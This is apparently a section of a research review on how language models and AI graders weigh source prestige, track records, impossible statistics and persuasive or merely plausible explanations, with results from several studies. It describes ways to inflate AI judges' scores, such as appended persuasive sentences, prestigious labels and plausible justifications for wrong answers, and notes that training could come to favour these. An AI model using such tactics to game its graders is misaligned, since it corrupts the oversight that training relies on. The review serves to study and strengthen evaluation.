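In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured how much the outlet mattered compared with the evidence in the article. They showed models screenshots of news stories under the names of eight outlets, from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*. Each story had a well-sourced version with named sources and public records, and a poorly sourced version with anonymous sources and sensational language. Both versions gave the same facts and were nearly the same length.

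They fitted a regression to the log-odds that the model would call the source credible:

credibility = constant + 2.92 × outlet + 1.62 × evidence

With both variables standardized, the outlet counted for 1.79 times as much as the evidence (95% interval 1.41 to 2.36). The model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated a poorly sourced story from a well-known quality outlet as credible, but not a well-sourced story from a tabloid. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended almost entirely on the text, so it could tell the well-sourced and poorly sourced versions apart.

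Across seven models, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. It is easy to overinterpret because the question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and an outlet's name is a much better basis for answering that than one article. A question about whether the story was true might have given a lower ratio. The ratio also depends on the materials. Using eight respected newspapers would have made the outlet effect smaller, and a wider gap between the two versions of each story would have made the evidence effect larger.

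The model's scores did follow reputation fairly closely. Their rank correlation with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, was 0.88. The interval was wide, from 0.26 to 1.00, because there were only eight outlets. The model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the website ranked them the other way around.

### Swapping the track records of two sources

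A model may favor a famous newspaper because it has learned that the paper is usually right, or only because the name appears alongside praise. Researchers can separate these explanations by replacing the name with a record of the source's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did this in the track-record experiment mentioned earlier, which tested models as readers on 500 invented cases.

One case concerns the location of a reference binder. A trusted record from 10:00 places it in one of two cabinets. Later, one source reports it in the upper cabinet and another reports it in the lower one. The model also receives each source's track record on eight earlier verified cases, in which one source was right seven times and the other four times. The model must choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. In a matched version, the researchers swap the two sources' track records and change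 nothing else.

If source A supports the upper cabinet and source B the lower, then

swap effect = P(lower | B has the better record) − P(lower | A has the better record)

The swap effect is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the better record, 0 for one that ignores the records, and −100 for one that always follows the worse record. In a separate request, the researchers also asked the model which source had the better record. They did not show the model this answer when it made its choice.

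The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The middle column comes from versions in which both sources had the same record, and "equal" was the correct answer. It averages the cases with two good records and those with two poor ones.

| Model | Named the better source | Recognized equal records | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 99% | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 73.0 |
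| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 41% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 44% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 2% | 0.0 |

All seven models could name the better source, but their choices depended on the records to different degrees, from completely (GPT-6 Sol) to not at all (Qwen3.8-27B). Kimi K2.6 had a swap effect of 88.3 points.

The results for equal records suggest that some models' recognition was weaker than it looks. When two records were the same, Qwen3.8-27B nearly always failed to say so. The two models that reliably recognized equal records also had the largest swap effects in the table. Part of the gap between recognition and use may therefore come from a shallow understanding of the records. This explanation fits GPT-5.4 less well, because it gave the exact number of correct reports for a single source 95% of the time,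 yet swapping the records barely affected its choices.

#### Can a zero be reasonable?

Zhang and colleagues do not assign a correct answer to these choices, and a swap effect of 0 is not always a mistake. If a source was right in seven of eight cases, its report favors the cabinet it names by about 7 to 1, while a report from a source that was right half the time is no evidence either way. But the trusted record from 10:00 is also evidence, so a reader who thought the binder more than seven times as likely to have stayed put as to have moved could choose the same cabinet in both versions. Forced choices also hide changes in confidence, since a model might go from 95% to 70% sure of the upper cabinet without changing its answer.

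This defense fits a model whose other choices also follow the evidence, but Qwen3.5-27B's did not. Its choices shifted by 44 points depending on whether the reports came before or after the trusted record in the prompt, even though the times of the events stayed the same. A sensible weighing of the evidence would not depend so heavily on paragraph order. The order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol.

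#### Independent reports

The same cases tested whether models count evidence roots or messages. In the simplest version, one messenger passes on one observation. In the other versions, the same messenger repeats it, a second messenger also passes it on, or a second messenger passes on a separate observation. Only the separate observation adds an evidence root.

GPT-5.4 handled this almost ideally. Repetition shifted its choices by 3 points, and adding a second messenger with the same observation shifted them by 1 more, while replacing that observation with a separate one shifted them by 75. A model can therefore respond strongly to whether reports are independent and hardly at all to a source's past accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished less sharply between the three changes, which shifted its choices by 17, 10 and 27 points. A separate observation shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points,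 but repetition shifted them 23 points in the opposite direction, as though repeating a report counted against it.

Most of these models handled repetition better than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested. They were generally newer, and their prompts stated which observation each message came from. A grader that reads eight web pages about one trial usually has to infer that they all describe the same trial.

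#### Making the record count

Zhang and colleagues next tried to increase the influence of the records without adding evidence. They gave three Qwen models all 500 cases with different texts inserted just before the final question. One text restated the relevant facts in prose. Another organized the same facts by source. A third was the organized version plus an instruction to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events. A control text of similar length added nothing relevant. The table shows the swap effect in points.

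| Model | No addition | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Facts organized | Organized, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts near the question gave the records some influence in the two larger models. Arranging the facts neatly increased that influence only a little, and adding the rule increased it much more. The rule names past reliability explicitly, so these models may have just been following an instruction, but that would be enough for a developer writing a judge's prompt. With the rule, all three models still answered correctly in every case where a final trusted record settled the answer.

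The smaller model's choices did not change with the records under any condition, although the rule did raise the effect of a separate observation on that model from 36 to 58 points. Qwen3.8-27B was not part of this experiment. In another test, adding the exact counts of past successes raised the swap effect to about 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

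The wording of an instruction seems to matter. Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any source but didn't say what to judge by instead, and the instruction barely worked. Liao and Cao told a model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which cut the outlet's effect by 89%. Zhang and colleagues also gave models a rule for what to weigh. The tasks and models differed too much for a firm comparison, and ignoring the outlet would be poor advice when its reputation is informative. A judge's prompt would do better to explain what makes a source reliable than to warn against bias in general.

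### When a label is evidence and when it is prejudice

Reacting to a prestigious label and weighing a record of accuracy are different abilities. A model could prefer government agencies to bloggers but ignore a list of an agency's mistakes, or it could follow such lists exactly without preferring either kind of source. The Qwen family may show the first pattern, since older models ranked institutions above individuals and several newer ones ignored track records, but none of these studies ran both tests on the same model.

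A direct test would set a source's prestige against its record, for example by describing a government agency as correct in four of eight past reports and a social media user as correct in seven of eight. The agency may still be the better source, because eight cases are few and a label can summarize a great deal of earlier experience. Suppose that experience justifies expecting 90% accuracy from the agency and 50% from the user, and that each expectation deserves as much weight as ten checked reports. Adding the eight new reports leaves the agency slightly ahead, with an expected accuracy of 13/18, or 72%, against 12/18, or 67%, for the user. With eighty new reports at the same success rates, the figures are 54% for the agency and 83% for the user. A model that weighs evidence should therefore switch from the agency to the user as the record grows, while one that follows prestige will stay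 with the agency.

A source label is legitimate evidence if it predicts accuracy on that kind of claim and adds information that isn't in the text. An expert's answer to a medical question is more likely to be right than a stranger's, and a judge may be unable to check every step. Some of GPT-4o's 18-point shift toward the expert label could therefore be justified. To estimate how much, researchers would need to know how often experts' answers are better than those of unknown authors when the judge finds them about equally good.

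The same defense doesn't work for short stories, because a story's quality depends on the text and not on the author's education. Yet Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) found larger shifts for stories (23 points) than for factual questions (18 points), averaged over all the labels and judges they tested. If the judges had been using the labels as evidence of accuracy, the shifts should have been larger for factual questions. They may have relied on the labels more when quality was harder to judge.

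Treating equivalent descriptions of a source differently is another sign that a model is reacting to wording rather than reliability. Khan and colleagues found that models responded differently when a source's age was given as "established in" a certain year than when it was given as a number of years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle.

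A source label that is good evidence in ordinary reading can be a poor basis for a reward, because in training the model that writes the answer also names its sources. Track records have the same problem. If the model writes that a source has been right in seven of eight cases, the grader just has another claim to check, unless it can get the record from elsewhere.

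## Tests in which evidence looks rigorous but is not

A reader can sometimes judge a source from its evidence, without a label or a track record. An analyst who reports a figure more precise than the data allow has made a mistake or invented something, and anyone who compares the figure with the data can see it. Most of the experiments below tested whether models notice such flaws when they read evidence to answer a question. A few tested reward models or AI judges.

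### Early evidence that relevance mattered most

In 2024, language models seemed to pay little attention to signs of rigor. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and web page passages supporting each side. Five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", then answered using only those passages. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

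The researchers then had another model edit the passages that argued for "yes". As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, which should make a passage more credible, left win rates about the same or lowered them. Making a passage more relevant by opening with a sentence that named the question raised win rates substantially.

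Later experiments gave partly different results. Newer models responded strongly to the named institution or outlet in the tests with swapped labels, and describing a careful method had a large effect in the next experiment. The task may explain the difference as much as the models do. The web passages varied in how directly they addressed the question, whereas every source in the later experiments answered it, so relevance could not decide the outcome.

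### Four sources and an impossible interval

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran more than a million trials. In each, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity, then gave its own estimate. In one version, the quantity was the share of customers that a company called Aurex keeps, and the sources were a senior partner at an investment firm, the firm's own analyst, a bank, and another company that knew Aurex's figures. Two other versions were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

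The analyst's message came in six forms. The table shows them for customer retention.

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to "75% retention" |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing |
| Suitable method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a standard correction |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 72% to 78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
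| Unsuitable method | Jargon about a cohort baseline and a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same jargon, with a measure of fit (R² = 0.89) |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far an estimate could be off through chance in sampling. For a rate of 75% among 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 0.88 percentage points. The interval should extend 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 73.3% to 76.7%. That is about 3.5 points wide, but the analyst's interval is only 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

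The flaws in the other two versions are less clear-cut. The advertising analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. A permutation test compares the result with every other possible assignment. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so this test can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029. But the analyst doesn't claim to have used a permutation test, and other tests don't have this minimum. The disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the maximum at about 0.75 because both measurements are noisy. They also cite published correlations of about 0.87, so 0.97 is suspicious but not impossible.

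To measure reliance on the analyst, the researchers calculated a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' estimates. Suppose the partner estimates 45%, the bank 48% and the other company 45%, so the consensus is 46%, and the analyst estimates 75%. If the model estimates 66%, the index is (66 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 0.69. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the analyst's.

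### How much the impossible figures counted

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over a bare claim across six models. Unsuitable jargon had little effect on the estimates, so not every kind of technical language swayed the models. But adding impossible statistics to the description of the method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57.

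Results differed greatly between topics, which the average does not show. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of influence. They measured how far a model's average estimate moved when each of the four sources switched between a high and a low figure, then divided the analyst's effect by the total. Equal weighting would give the analyst a 25% share. All the analysts in this table described a suitable method.

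| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
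| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The flaw is plainest in the retention test. There, the analyst had no more influence on Opus and Sonnet with the impossible interval than with no statistics, and for GPT-5.4 the two were within a point of each other. The other three models partly credited the interval. In the disease prevalence test, the suspicious correlation influenced all six models more than the ordinary one did. In the advertising test, the impossible p-value influenced them at least as much as the valid one did.

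A separate test that asked for no estimate confirms that some models discounted the impossible interval. It asked models which source they would rely on most for retention. Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the analyst gave no statistics, 98% with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one.

Some messages disclosed a source's possible conflict of interest, for example that the bank's analyst had priced an earlier sale of Aurex shares. These disclosures shifted the index by only 0.018 on average, much less than the statistics did. That average may understate the models' response to them, because a conflict on the analyst's side and one on the bank's side should push the index in opposite directions, and Pradhan and Goley don't report them separately. One supposed conflict also reads more like a recommendation, because it mentions that the disease analyst's model had predicted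 an earlier surge.

### Noticing a flaw without discounting for it

Models often found these flaws when this was their only task. The researchers showed each model only the analyst's message and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer and look for problems. Another model then checked whether the review named the specific flaw.

All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them identified the suspicious correlation 75 to 97% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. No model identified the advertising flaw more than 23% of the time. The disease version shows the widest gap between detecting a flaw and discounting for it, because five models usually recognized that the correlation was too high, yet it increased the analyst's influence in the chat.

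The reviews also criticized every valid message, so the detection rates may overstate how well the models distinguished good statistics from bad. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) measured a similar problem in seven AI judges, using answers that relied on clauses no longer in force. Counting any objection as a success, rather than only the correct one, raised the judges' detection rates by 19 to 74 points. Even when given a record of each clause's status, each judge flagged 2 to 37 of the 42 correct answers.

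Five of the six models in the chat experiment showed their written reasoning. On retention, they questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of cases, depending on the model, but still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77% of those cases. OLMo flagged possible "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one looks impressive), then adopted the analyst's 75% in full. On disease prevalence, Opus wrote that the correlation "could reflect overfitting", then cited it as a strength. The models questioned the statistics in no more than about 6% of cases on the other two topics.

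These percentages are rough because an AI judge classified the reasoning. In a sample of 100 cases, the judge marked 21 as questioning the statistic and a human marked 24, but they both marked only 13 of the same cases.

Endorsing a source after noticing a flaw can be reasonable. The analyst had data on 2,400 accounts, while the partner offered only an impression, and the interval could be a typing error. Still, an impossible interval should reduce trust in the analyst. Suppose 70% of analysts who describe such a method are competent, and that 1% of competent analysts and 10% of the others would report an impossible interval. After seeing one, a reader should put the chance that this analyst is competent at 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.030), or 19%. On these assumptions, a reader should trust the analyst less than if the message had included no statistics. Opus did so when it chose the most reliable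 source, but not when it estimated retention.

### Prompts that ask for verification

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the models' instructions. The first, a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. The second was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that weren't. The third was a checklist for judging whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded what the measurements allowed, and whether the method suited the study. Under the checklist, the models were also to give less weight to any source that failed.

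The researchers conclude that prompting produced blanket skepticism, because models that grew less trusting of impossible statistics usually grew less trusting of valid ones too. Their figures look more favorable than that. Each cell shows the index with valid statistics minus the index with impossible ones.

| Model | No addition | Verify the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 − 0.67 = 0.01 | 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22 |
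| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08 | 0.55 − 0.49 = 0.06 | 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 − 0.39 = 0.01 | 0.37 − 0.35 = 0.02 | 0.52 − 0.38 = 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.00 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.00 | 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 − 0.65 = 0.06 | 0.55 − 0.46 = 0.09 | 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 − 0.48 = 0.10 | 0.43 − 0.29 = 0.14 | 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 |

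The checklist widened the gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones in all six models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, with reliance dropping by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. Reliance on valid statistics fell considerably in Opus and Sonnet but rose in Haiku, Qwen and OLMo. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so the smallest ones may be noise.

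For a grader, the difference between scores would matter more than the scores themselves, because training depends on that difference. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know the flaws in advance. But its three checks are standard, and a developer could include them without knowing which answers would fail. It is less clear whether a model could apply thirty such checks as well as three.

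Asking AI judges to verify what they read also helped on a longer task, though they still missed most errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers. Each error contradicted something else in the same paper, such as a figure in the results. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors. When told to check figures and claims against each other, they found 22.2%.

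### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley looked for a cause in the internal activations of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take these activations as input, on one topic and tested them on another. A probe that works on a new topic probably relies on something more general than particular words.

In the four-source chat, probes for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the scores for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models have a signal for invalid numbers but suppress it when they combine sources.

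The case for suppression is weaker than these scores suggest. Some of the probes trained on isolated messages reversed the labels on the new topic, ranking valid figures as impossible and vice versa. The researchers counted these reversals as successes because the probes still separated the two groups, but a general representation of which statistics are valid would not reverse between topics. In the four-source chat, a probe trained and tested only on retention scored 0.995 in OLMo. This means OLMo represented the strange interval, or at least its unusual digits, but in a way that did not carry over to other topics.

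A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects, so the researchers tested this with *causal tracing*, mainly on Qwen. They disrupted the model's estimate by adding random noise to its representation of the analyst's description, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see how much of the estimate came back. Restoring the description brought much of it back in the lower layers, but in the upper layers the position just before the model's answer mattered more. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. When most sources agreed with the analyst, the description had almost no effect.

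In a related analysis, parts of the network reduced the analyst's influence when the method was unsuitable, but none did so when the statistics were impossible. Both analyses skipped the model's written reasoning. The blind spot persisted with reasoning on or off in the four models tested both ways.

#### Stages of training

OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of post-training, so the researchers could look for the stage where the problem appeared. They compared the index between suitable and unsuitable methods, and between valid and impossible statistics.

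| Stage | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference optimization | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Sensitivity to the method dipped after preference optimization, then grew during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Sensitivity to the validity of statistics stayed small and was distinguishable from zero only in the last two stages. The margins of error for all four stages overlap, so reinforcement learning may have helped a little or not at all. This model already had the weakness after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't have created it. The researchers did not test the base model, so it is unclear whether the weakness came from pretraining.

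### How reward models judge reasoning

An impossible interval contradicts the sample size stated beside it, so a grader could catch it by checking whether the parts of an answer fit together, without knowing anything about the source. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking in mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They tested four open reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct, instead of predicting which answer people prefer.

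The researchers changed one part of the input at a time and measured how far the score moved. Removing the question moved it least, removing the last half of the solution generally moved it more, and removing everything except the final answer moved it most. Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, also moved the score more than removing the question.

They then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests, for a strong answer model and a weak one.

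| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the solution removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Last half of the solution removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. Leaving out the question reduced the strong model's 2.1-point gain by 0.4 points, about a fifth, and the weak model's 10.4-point gain by 3.0. Small losses are understandable because a written solution usually repeats the key facts of the question. Supplying the wrong question lowered the weak model's results much more, which shows that the reward model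 compared the solution with the question when it had one.

An AI judge can be more accurate without the question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), removing the question raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad answers) from 0.645 to 0.790. The researchers had predicted a fall of at least 0.10.

A grader that relies on coherence can penalize an answer that contradicts itself, but it will miss a false premise, such as a misreported trial result, if every later step is consistent with it. Xu and colleagues tested only mathematical solutions, so we can only infer how their reward models would treat cited evidence.

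Bad reasoning sometimes reduces the influence of a correct answer. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve school mathematics problems and gave it faulty working that ended in the correct answer. It solved 54% of them, compared with 24% with no help and 97% with sound working. On science questions, an explanation that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory raised accuracy from 73% to 88%, close to the 91.5% with proper evidence. However, every guess in this test was right, so a model that believed all of them would have done well.

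### From readers to graders

The readers in the chat experiment had to produce an estimate, whereas a grader scores somebody else's answer. A grader could be more likely to notice flawed evidence because it is told to evaluate the answer, as in the review of the isolated message. But it also has to weigh relevance, completeness and style, so it may overlook a flawed statistic.

The closest evidence on grading comes from AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) began with 133 accepted papers on AI. A language model broke the logic of each in up to three ways, by misstating a finding, adding an unsupported conclusion or changing a result that the conclusions depended on. Other versions had only harmless changes to spelling, grammar or layout. Twelve review systems, using models such as GPT-4.1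 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the papers.

None of the systems reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits, whether in scores, tone or number of comments on soundness. Averaged over these three measures, the largest difference was 0.13 standard deviations. As a check, the researchers created reviews that mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and for these the average difference was 1.7 standard deviations. Some of the flaws were slight, and human checkers judged that about one edit in ten did not damage the paper's soundness. A good reviewer might not lower the score for every flaw, but should have reacted to some.

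Alharbi's AI reviewers also failed to separate good papers from bad. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including rejected papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. Unlike the judges in the tests with author labels, they gave almost the same scores whether the authors appeared to come from prestigious or obscure institutions. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

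AI judges can therefore also notice a flaw without discounting for it, although these reviewers used older models and read whole papers instead of short answers. Whether the findings apply to reward models is more speculative. Most reward models score an answer in a single pass, without written reasoning or instructions to which a developer could add a checklist. In that respect they resemble the readers with reasoning switched off, which also gave impossible statistics nearly full credit. But reward models learn from judgments of quality, which could make them more sensitive to bad statistics or teach them to reward any precise-looking number. Researchers could test this by putting the analyst's three versions (no interval, a valid interval and an impossible one) into otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores.

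## Tests in which an advocate argues for the wrong answer

An advocate argues for its side whether or not that side is right, so its assertion is not evidence. Its reasons still might be, because a judge can check some of them. In the experiments below, a model is given arguments by at least one advocate, which often argues for the wrong answer. Some of the experiments tested AI judges and others tested models acting as readers or agents, but none tested a reward model.

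### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sentence with no mathematical content could raise the score of a wrong solution. They took 40 to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without a persuasive sentence. The table covers four of the judges, so each technique has 24 combinations of judge and benchmark.

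| Technique | What the added sentence claims | Combinations where the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves a return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will agree | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has validated the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
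| Flattery | An expert like the judge will see the merit | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked under hard conditions | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

The averages Hwang and colleagues report leave out cases in which the score stayed the same or fell. With those cases included, appeals to the majority and to pity slightly lowered scores. The largest single increase was 8%, when the appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

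The researchers conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations and fell by 0.7% on average. It gave solutions lower scores on all six benchmarks when they included an appeal to the majority. An ideal judge would have ignored the appeal because the mathematics had not changed.

Even without persuasion, the four judges gave these wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some of those points may be fair partial credit, but failing to penalize the mistakes reduced the judges' accuracy far more than the persuasive sentences did.

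A small bonus can still decide a close comparison. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, the appeal to consistency raised one side's wins from 36% to 42%. Nearly all the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%. The effects of different techniques also added up, and consistency and identity together raised this judge's scores by 6 to 11%, depending on the benchmark. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, apparently because it repeated the persuasive claims in its reasoning.

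### A neutral truth against a persuasive falsehood

An advocate can also write the whole answer. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the right answer to a TruthfulQA question neutrally, while another copy defended a false answer with emotion and total certainty. A third copy judged which answer was correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

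The researchers weighted each mistake by the judge's confidence, c:

weighted override rate = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

Here c is the judge's stated rating, as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the probability it gave to its choice. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. If a judge is wrong on two questions out of ten with a confidence of 0.9, and right on the other eight with a confidence of 0.6, its plain error rate is 20%, but its weighted error rate is 1.8 / 6.6, or 27%.

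Most models had their lowest weighted rate when answers were limited to about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out detail the judge needs, while long ones give the advocate room for rhetoric. Most models did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on its adversarial ones.

The experiment can't show how much of the error was due to rhetoric, because the false answer was always the persuasive one. One question asked which Spanish club with "Real" in its name and a white and black kit helped found La Liga. The right answer is Real Unión, but the advocate argued for Real Madrid. A small model might choose Real Madrid even if both answers were written plainly. To measure the effect of rhetoric, the researchers would have needed to also present the same false answer in neutral prose.

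### Plausible reasons without the rhetoric

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges assess answers with and without supporting text. Each of the 14 judges saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. Each was presented either on its own or with a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the justifications, reasoning and arguments.

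| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Any of the three explanations made judges accept more wrong answers, and the persuasive ones had no greater effect than the plain ones. Three models also rated how rhetorical each text was, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with the size of the effect. In one version of the test, arguments that used threats, which were rated the most rhetorical, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points. Arguments that packed in information, which were rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

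Explanations persuaded judges only when they fit the answer. Text with no details about the question made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter.

Plausibility therefore mattered more than rhetoric in this test. But the persuasive arguments were rewritten from the step-by-step reasoning and gave much the same reasons, so the result shows only that rhetoric adds little to plausible reasons. Rhetoric might still have an effect on its own. The test also provides little evidence about extreme rhetoric, because even the most rhetorical technique averaged only 3 out of 5 for rhetoric.

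Hwang and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much persuasive phrases can raise scores without giving reasons. Their strongest technique raised scores by about 0.02 of the full scale. When Cai and colleagues used numerical scales, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 of the scale. The gap is large, although the tasks and judges differed. Every wrong solution in the mathematics test already included its working, which is itself a plausible explanation. That may be one reason the scores were so high before anyone added a persuasive phrase.

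#### A lower bar for every answer

Explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. *Signal detection theory* separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept:

discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

strictness = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

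Here z converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84 but hardly changes discrimination (0.54 to 0.61). The judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A sound judge would have become better at this, because it could check the details named in the explanation against the image.

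If every answer in a training run came with an equally plausible explanation, and the judge became equally lenient toward all of them, the same answer would still score highest. But if only some answers had explanations, those would score higher whether or not they were correct, so training would favor adding a plausible justification to every answer.

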